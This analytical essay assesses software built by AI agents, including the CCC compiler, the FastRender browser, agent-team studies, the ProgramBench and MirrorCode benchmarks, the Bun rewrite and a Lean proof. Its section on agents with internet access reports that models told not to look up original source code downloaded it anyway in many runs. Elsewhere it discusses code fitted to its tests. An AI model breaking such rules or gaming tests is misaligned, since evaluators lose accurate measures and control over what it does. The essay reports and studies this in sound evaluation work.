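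A C compiler must report any violation of the rules that the C standard calls constraints, but CCC failed to do this when Jones tested it. For example, it accepted arithmetic on a structure, which is a group of values stored together, such as a name and a date. According to its guide, CCC's parser does no type checking during parsing, but Jones thought "no type checking" would be more accurate.

Jones wrote in *An LLM generated C compiler*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that CCC did well on correct C but very badly at detecting incorrect C. Jones blamed the training data, since most public C code has already been through a compiler and so contains few such errors. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that nearly all of the tests Carlini chose were valid programs. Jones pointed to a free collection of tests for the C standard's 80 constraint clauses. The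 agents would probably have done much better with it.

### How closely the agents fitted CCC to its tests

Lattner thought several of CCC's design choices suited its tests better than C programs in general. He concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well far beyond its test suite, and he thought its bug reports supported this. The fixed list of header folders that broke Hello World is a good example, because it probably suited the agents' own machine.

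Jones found a subtler case. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```c
x = a * b + c;
y = a * b + d;
```

When a program uses `a * b` twice, a good compiler calculates it once and reuses the result, an optimisation called common subexpression elimination. CCC contains code for this, but it hadn't performed the optimisation in the few small tests whose machine code Jones inspected. The program prints the right answer either way, so an agent whose tests check only the answer could see them all pass and miss the fault. To find it, someone would have to examine the compiler's output or count instructions, as Regehr later recommended.

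Regehr's random programs were a fairer test of Lattner's prediction because Carlini's agents had never worked with them. CCC miscompiled many of them at first, but after Codex fixed 11 bugs, CCC miscompiled none of the last 200,000 or so programs from each generator. A compiler that passes 200,000 independent tests probably fails on fewer than 1 in 67,000 programs of that kind, at the 95% confidence level.

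Regehr had thought this far from certain beforehand, because the agents could have specialised the compiler so thoroughly for its original tests that fixing it would require a redesign. But CCC needed only a few repairs to work properly, at least for the part of C that his tools generate. Lattner was therefore right about the version that Anthropic released, but its problems were less fundamental than he suggested.

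The bugs were also closely related. According to Codex's summaries, all but one involved the size of a whole number or whether it could be negative. In C, for instance, `-8u` can't be negative, so in 32 bits it wraps around to 4,294,967,288. CCC could treat it as −8 instead, so dividing it by 2 would give −4 rather than 2,147,483,644.

According to Regehr, these were mostly mistakes a person would make by not reading the standard carefully. He couldn't remember finding any like them in GCC, and had found perhaps one or two in Clang when it was very new. He still thought many programmers couldn't write a compiler as capable as CCC in six months. He quoted George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on a program for analysing C and was still fixing bugs a year later. But Regehr wrote that people who work on production compilers wouldn't find CCC useful even as a prototype.

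### The SQLite benchmark

The most widely repeated criticism of CCC's quality came from harshanu.space. The reviewer compiled the SQLite database with CCC and GCC, then ran the same 42 operations on each build, using two similar virtual machines. The GCC build, compiled with optimisation off, finished in 10.3 seconds. The CCC build took 2 hours and 6 minutes, which the reviewer reported as 737 times slower.

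That number describes almost none of the individual operations. The reviewer published times for eight of them, including these seven:

| Operation | GCC | CCC | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find rows whose value is not in the second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 |
| Join the two tables and group the results | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 |
| Find rows whose value is in the second table | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777 |
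| Join the two tables and count the results | 0.003 s | 1.06 s | 354 |
| Group one table and sort the groups | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 |
| Delete a table | 0.051 s | 0.057 s | 1.1 |

The first query took nearly 99% of the 7,518 seconds of processor time that CCC's version used. Without that query, CCC's version needed about 86 seconds and GCC's about 9.6, a ninefold difference. Without the next two queries in the table as well, CCC's time falls to about 18 seconds, a little under twice GCC's.

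These remainders are rough because they are small differences between large numbers. The reviewer also didn't say whether the times for single queries were processor time or elapsed time. If they were elapsed time, the comparison without the first query should use elapsed totals too, and the slowdown would be about 12 to 16 times. Either way, one query made a compiler that produces slow code seem hundreds of times worse. In a discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter repeated the 158,000 figure as a possible slowdown for SQLite as a whole.

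### Why one query took two hours

The reviewer blamed the way CCC used registers. A processor can work on values in registers much faster than on values in memory, so a good compiler keeps the variables used most often in registers. CCC kept nearly every variable in memory and moved each one through a single register whenever the program needed it. In a small test with 32 variables, the reviewer found that this made CCC's version 4.2 times slower than GCC's with optimisation off. CCC's version of SQLite was also nearly three times as large, so less of it fitted in the processor's fast memory. The reviewer estimated that this would slow it by a further two to three times.

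Both problems are real, but together they make the program at most about 12 or 13 times slower. If every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take 12 times as long. The reviewer was therefore wrong to argue that the problems compounded over a billion steps to make the program 158,000 times slower.

The billion came from comparing each of the 100,000 rows with each of the 10,000. GCC's version can't have done this:

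1,000,000,000 steps ÷ 0.047 seconds ≈ 21 billion steps per second

An ordinary processor core runs a few billion cycles per second, and SQLite needs many cycles to examine one row, so the SQLite compiled with GCC must have done far less work than the one compiled with CCC.

SQLite normally has a much quicker method for such a query. It reads the second table once, stores the values in a sorted list and looks up each row of the main table in that list. *WHERE NOT IN query plan optimization* (ddevienne, 2022), a post on SQLite's forum, includes a query plan that shows this for a similar query. The plan lists the inner query as a stored list, without the label SQLite adds when it must repeat an inner query for every row.

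CCC's version may have built that list again for every row. GCC's version inserted 100,000 rows in 0.065 seconds, so at the same speed it could build a list of 10,000 in about 0.0065 seconds, and building the list 100,000 times would take about 650 seconds. CCC's version took about 11 times that long, which is close to the slowdown expected from its inefficient code. This estimate is rough, because CCC's version was only 1.7 times slower at inserting rows into a table, and building a sorted list takes more work. But repeated rebuilding explains the result much better than registers alone.

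SQLite once had a fault with this pattern. A bug report from SQLite (2016) describes a query that ran an inner query inside a loop, so the work grew with the square of the table's size. The developers introduced the fault that March and fixed it in July, and the reviewer used a much later version. GCC's build of the same source code was also fast, so the old fault can't be the cause. CCC may instead have mistranslated the part of SQLite that decides how to run a query or whether to reuse a list. Two of the other very slow operations joined tables, where a bad plan can also cause a huge amount of repeated work.

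If so, the slow query is evidence of a correctness bug in CCC. The reviewer's tests of SQLite's answers couldn't have caught the bug, because SQLite gives the same answer whether it builds a list once or 100,000 times.

This diagnosis is only likely, but an outsider could test it in an afternoon. SQLite's `EXPLAIN QUERY PLAN` command shows the plan for running a query. If the plans from the two versions differ, that would suggest a fault in planning rather than in carrying out the plan, and identical plans would suggest the reverse. With both tables doubled in size, the query should take about four times as long if SQLite rebuilds the list for every row, but only slightly more than twice as long if it builds the list once. The tester could also compile SQLite with Regehr's repaired copy of CCC. If the query became fast, one of the 11 bugs was probably responsible.

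### Later speed tests

Other tests found slowdowns much closer to ninefold than to 737-fold. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran used a program that simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. CCC's version gave the right output in every case but took 2.76 times as long as GCC's optimised version. It was 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version, so Carlini's statement that CCC's code is less efficient than unoptimised GCC code is not true of every program.

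Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a satire that praises CCC in the language of revolutionary propaganda, but it contains detailed measurements of eight C programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard collection for comparing processors. On average, the programs lost over 70% of their performance when compiled with CCC instead of GCC. A program that loses 70% takes 3.3 times as long to run. The smallest loss was under 35%.

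One of the eight programs is a version of GCC. CCC's build of it crashed every time on an Arm processor and completed only some of its runs on PCs. When it finished, it took about four times as long as GCC's build. This is an important exception to the mostly correct results from February, because the program is large and real, and GCC compiled it without trouble.

Chips and Cheese also showed that the size of the slowdown depends partly on the processor. In a loop that repeatedly reads a position from an array and then jumps to that position, GCC used one instruction for the essential step. On a PC, CCC used a chain of nine, partly because it sent the value to memory and back. The newest AMD and Intel processors can skip most of this extra data movement and lost only about two cycles per step. Recent Arm processors lost six or seven, and simpler processors lost more.

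### Changing CCC after its release

Regehr's work also tests whether people can build on CCC. He isn't a Rust programmer and left the repairs to Codex. He had half expected clumsy patches that would cause new problems, but his later tests found no new problems. Codex runs on a different company's model than the one that wrote CCC, so the repairs didn't depend on a model's familiarity with its own code. Regehr didn't try to judge whether the fixes were well written.

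CCC's biggest weakness was its use of registers. Fixing this meant adding a major missing part, which is harder than repairing a bug. *LCCC*, the modified copy of CCC, adds a method for assigning variables to registers, along with many other optimisations. Its developer reports that a program for finding prime numbers takes about 1.1 times as long to run when compiled with LCCC as with GCC. This is good evidence that CCC's design left room for improvement, since the program consists mostly of ordinary loops and array accesses.

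The developer's most impressive figure is much less informative. A program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two, reportedly runs 478 times as fast when compiled with LCCC as with GCC. The usual test program calls itself twice for each number and makes about 331 million calls to find the 40th. LCCC can turn this pattern into a loop of about 40 steps. The speedup depends mainly on which Fibonacci number the tester chooses, and few real programs contain such a pattern. The optimisation fits LCCC to a popular speed test, much as Carlini's agents had fitted its predecessor to tests of correct output.

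## Comparisons that show what the agents added

FastRender displayed Wikipedia with the help of a model, a harness, several outside libraries, the published web standards and Lin's instructions. One demonstration can't show how much each contributed, because they were all present at once. To find out, someone has to change one and keep the rest the same. Nobody appears to have done this strictly for either project, but a few other projects come close, and researchers have since run controlled experiments on smaller programs.

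### One agent instead of hundreds

embedding-shapes, who had criticised Cursor's announcement, first considered generating millions of lines of code automatically too, according to embedding-shape, in *Building a Basic HTML/CSS Browser Using Human Intelligence and AI Assistance*. Instead, the programmer spent three days working with a single agent. The rules, set out on Hacker News by embedding-shape, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, ruled out other people's Rust libraries but allowed those that commonly come with an operating system. The browser had to run on Linux, Windows and macOS and display some websites. It came to about 20,000 lines, of which 14,000 were the engine and its Linux support. It displays HTML and CSS but can't run JavaScript.

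The one-agent browser is a useful comparison with FastRender because its agent also used GPT-5.2, as embedding-shape explained in the same discussion, and because Willison tried both browsers on his own blog. Willison found that the one-agent browser put everything in the right place and displayed the colour gradients and icon correctly, but one picture was missing. FastRender had repeated a quotation mark several times. On this page, FastRender had no visible advantage over the one-agent browser, although Cursor's agents wrote roughly 1.3 million lines, about 65 times as many.

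The small browser's agent had to write its own HTML parser, CSS parser and flexbox layout, for which FastRender used html5ever, cssparser and Taffy. GPT-5.2 could therefore write at least basic versions of these parts, enough for a simple browser. The libraries probably saved Cursor's agents some work and handled unusual pages better.

The agent didn't seem to need the web's test suites either. In a reply to hedgehog, embedding-shapes wrote that the repository contained some specifications and the web-platform-tests, but that, judging by its logs, the agent seemed never to have opened them. These tests may matter more for the many odd cases a full browser must handle than for displaying a blog.

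Willison had thought that a browser would take a sophisticated harness and millions of lines of code. He changed his mind, and now expects a small team with AI assistance to build a production-grade browser by 2029. He was right that a basic browser doesn't need a swarm, but Cursor's agents were also working on a JavaScript engine, though it was switched off in January, and nobody knows how well one agent would have handled that. A skilled programmer also steered the single agent for three days, whereas nobody could steer FastRender's agents during a run, so the programmer may have done some of the work of Cursor's planners.

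### Controlled tests of agent teams

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares agents working without a person. OpenAI's Codex rebuilt existing programs, either alone or with permission to delegate parts of the work to as many as 20 subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, programs built with subagents passed roughly 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much, and a single agent did at least as well for the same money.

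Results also varied a lot by chance. With one model, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the average gain from subagents. Comparing two browsers, each built once, therefore gives weak evidence about how many agents to use, unless the difference between them is as large as the one in code size.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks. The table gives the average results on 16 hard tasks for three successive OpenAI models. The "probing" column is for a single agent given a short extra instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code.

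| Model | Tests passed by one agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from probing | Extra cost of subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points | 275% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points | 291% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points | 176% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, much of the benefit of a team seems to have come from extra checking. One task was to rebuild atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases. When a single agent stopped work, its program passed 47% of the hidden tests. A team reached 77%, and a single agent told to do extra checking reached 75%. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent reached 88%, so a team could add little.

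These runs usually lasted under an hour or two, so Lyu and colleagues also tried longer ones, which are more like FastRender's. They had agents work on three hard programs, with single agents running for up to 20 hours. Teams initially made less progress per dollar than single agents but eventually overtook them on two of the programs, though their lead was clear on only one. On the third, a compiler for the language Solidity, the teams finished behind.

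The teams also wrote much more code than single agents. For the same cost, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams wrote a median of 11,418 lines and passed 77.7% of the tests, while its single agents wrote 4,193 lines and passed 75.2%. The teams therefore wrote nearly three times as much code for a gain of 2.5 percentage points. The difference between the two browsers was similar but larger. However, the teams' code was better organised. On one program, a single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while a team divided its code among 22 files.

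A team's advantage in long runs may come partly from each subagent starting with an empty conversation. When Lyu and colleagues restarted a single agent every three hours, it made faster early progress than one that continued its old conversation. Carlini's loop similarly started a new session after each task.

A team of 20 is much smaller than a swarm of 2,000, and most of these programs are far smaller than a browser. But there is little reason to assume that larger swarms would do better on tightly connected software. Anthropic had swarms of different sizes, using different generations of Claude, build text-based fantasy games for 12 hours. It described coordination as much harder when agents depend on each other. A browser has many such dependencies. For example, one agent's layout code needs the styles that another agent's code calculates.

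### The same compiler with different models

Carlini had a better comparison for the compiler because he gave the task to successive Claude models. He reported that early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel.

Opus 4.5's failure to build a compiler that could handle large programs is good evidence that the tests and existing compilers don't account for most of Opus 4.6's success. GCC's source code and torture tests had been public for years when Carlini tried the earlier models, which presumably also saw a lot of compiler code in training. If copying or good tests were enough, Opus 4.5 should have succeeded too. However, this comparison can't rule out that Opus 4.6 was just better at recalling or adapting old code.

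The comparison with earlier models is less useful for the kernel. Carlini introduced the mixed builds with GCC after Opus 4.6's agents got stuck on it, and Opus 4.5 probably never got far enough for those builds to help. Carlini also didn't publish the earlier models' scores or say whether they had the same budget, number of agents and tests. He had more experience with the task each time, which may explain some of the improvement.

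A fair test would give each model the same files, the same budget and several attempts. No one, including Carlini, appears to have published such a test for the compiler with a later model. Newer claims tend to involve different tasks. The headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* credits Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, with building an operating system from scratch. Even if that is accurate, progress since CCC is hard to measure by comparing an operating system with a compiler.

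Benchmarks are better for this because every model gets the same tasks. With the same instructions and version of Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol's test pass rate on the hard programs was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol, though also newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly lower. But it stopped sooner and its token use cost about a third as much, so stopping early may explain its lower score.

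### Building programs without the original code

Some of the tasks in these experiments came from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to rebuild 200 open-source programs. The programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, the PHP interpreter and TCC, one of the C compilers Carlini's agents used as a test. An agent gets the original program's documentation and a copy it can run but can't read. It has no internet access and can choose its own programming language and design. The researchers then compare the new program's output with the original's, using tests the agent never sees.

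In the first results, from May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Opus 4.6, which wrote CCC, did so for 2.5%. By November, GPT-6.1 Sol working alone passed an average of 79.5% of the tests on 30 randomly chosen programs. This average isn't directly comparable with the May figures, because an agent can pass most of the tests for every program without reaching 95% on any.

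Differences in spending and access to tests may help explain why Opus 4.6 could build a compiler for Linux but failed to rebuild nearly all of these programs. It spent an average of $11.38 on each one, less than a thousandth of what CCC cost. It also couldn't see the tests, whereas Carlini's agents could run theirs as often as they liked. The limits of six hours and 1,000 steps per run probably weren't the main obstacle, since agents across all nine models chose to stop before reaching them in 98% of runs. They may often have stopped because they had no failing test to show that the work was unfinished, whereas Carlini's loop would have restarted them.

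Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the evaluation organisation METR, gives agents conditions closer to Carlini's. They can run many of the tests while they work and spend far more. One task took 19 days and cost $2,600. The agents still have no access to the original source code, the internet or third-party libraries. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the tests stay hidden so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers.

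Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The same model hadn't fully rebuilt any program in ProgramBench, where its average cost was $3.81. The two benchmarks use different programs, so the difference in results could have several causes. But it suggests that good tests and a large budget, both of which Carlini supplied, contribute a lot.

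On MirrorCode, leading models from a year earlier would have scored only about 30% and managed just the simpler programs, such as a calendar tool, according to The Decoder. Because the programs, tests and rules stay the same, this comparison is stronger evidence of better models than Carlini's experience with one compiler.

### What agents do when they can look up the answer

In early trials, Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access and set no explicit rules about how to use it. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project one program came from and downloaded its code from GitHub. The researchers then tested four models with internet access but told them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges read the record of each run, and a run counted as cheating if a majority agreed. The judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT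 5 mini on 1%.

In most of these cases, the agents looked up the source code. Some installed the original program through a package manager, which also put its source code on their machine. Opus 4.6 is the model that built CCC, so Carlini had good reason to keep his agents offline.

Blocking internet access doesn't remove files already on the machine. In early versions of ProgramBench, agents found leftover caches and build files that revealed how the original program worked. The researchers eventually moved each finished program to a clean machine without any other files from the build. Similarly, fuhsnn reported that Carlini's agents had other C compilers in their working directory. Those agents had a legitimate use for the files, however.

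The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rebuilding handlr, a Rust program, it read the source of several libraries that Cargo had stored on the machine. Five judges called this cheating. The other four thought it was fine because the agent hadn't read the source of handlr itself. Programmers arguing about FastRender had neither the full record nor the written rules that these judges had, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't agree.

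Even offline, a model may remember the original code from training. Yang and colleagues tried to make this harder by requiring a different programming language from the original's. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the rest. The two Claude models may have scored lower because they had relied on remembered code, or because they were worse at the languages they switched to. The rise for the GPT models suggests that the choice of language itself affects scores, so this test can't isolate the effect of memory very well.

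Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding a program, though Epoch AI couldn't rule out that it helped.

*SWE-Recreation* (Ding and Xiao, 2026) restricts agents further. The agents rebuild real websites and mobile apps by looking at the screen and using a pointer and keyboard, as a customer would, and can't see the page's HTML, the source code or the server. This is closer to the old clean-room method than Carlini's setup was, because the agent has only the product's behaviour to work from, but the model could still have seen similar code in training.

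These benchmarks make it plausible that agents can build substantial programs without outside libraries. Cursor forbade libraries in a later run, which could have tested this for a browser, but outsiders could not check that run.

### Rewrites that start from the original

Some developers avoid the argument about "from scratch" by naming the code they start from. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

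Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files, then had agents translate the rest, with about 64 working at once. Two more agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code and had to look for reasons it was wrong. The work took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at list prices.

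Sumner had the original Zig code as a model for every file and a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. He merged the Rust version once it passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor, with none deleted or skipped. People later found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert` check, but Rust leaves out the code inside a `debug_assert!` when it builds the release version. If the program needs something that code does, the Rust release no longer does it.

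Unlike FastRender and CCC, the Rust version of Bun soon went into a product that many people use. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had been running on it since June. Willison (2026) found support for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained Bun 1.4.0 although the latest public release was 1.3.14.

Having the original didn't make the code noticeably cheaper. Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust cost about 21 cents each, compared with 20 cents for CCC, although the models and their prices differed. But having the original left far fewer decisions to the agents. Sumner wanted the same architecture and behaviour as before, and he acknowledged that the agents hadn't invented the design. He also kept existing components for some of the hardest work, including the JavaScript engine from Safari. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something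 went wrong, so the project is also weak evidence of what agents can do alone.

Translating a program can still be difficult. In Vals AI's *Code Migration*, a benchmark in which agents translate existing programs into other languages, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 67.7%, at about $44 per test. Claude Fable 5, a pre-release version of which Sumner used, scored 55.1%. Bun's tests, the repeated reviews and a developer who knew the program well probably contributed a lot to its much better result.

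### Proofs that a computer can check

Correctness is much easier to establish in formal mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 smaller theorems.

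Lean checked the whole argument, and another program confirmed that the final statement was the intended theorem and not an easier one. CCC could pass 99% of its tests and still miscompile a program that nobody had tried, but a proof that Lean accepts covers every case. Lean can also trace exactly what a proof assumes, and this one relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

None of this shows how independently the agents worked. Lean would have accepted the proof even if they had copied it from someone else or a person had written half of it. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof and built on Mathlib, a large human-written library of formal mathematics. Anthropic disclosed both and described the checking, not the mathematics, as new.

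Anthropic is the only source for how much people contributed. According to a longer account by the company, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes told the agents what to work on. For example, one researcher asked them to finish a particular theorem soon.

The harness also mattered. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University research group that kept a map of which theorems depended on which. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

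By November, agents had formalised the theorem again without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the theorem took 30 hours, about a ninth of the earlier run's 11 days. This suggests that the special platform was no longer essential. But the model was also newer and the team much larger, so we can't tell from the two runs which of these changes saved the time. The later run may also not be independent, because Anthropic already had a complete proof from the earlier one and the agents may have been able to read it.
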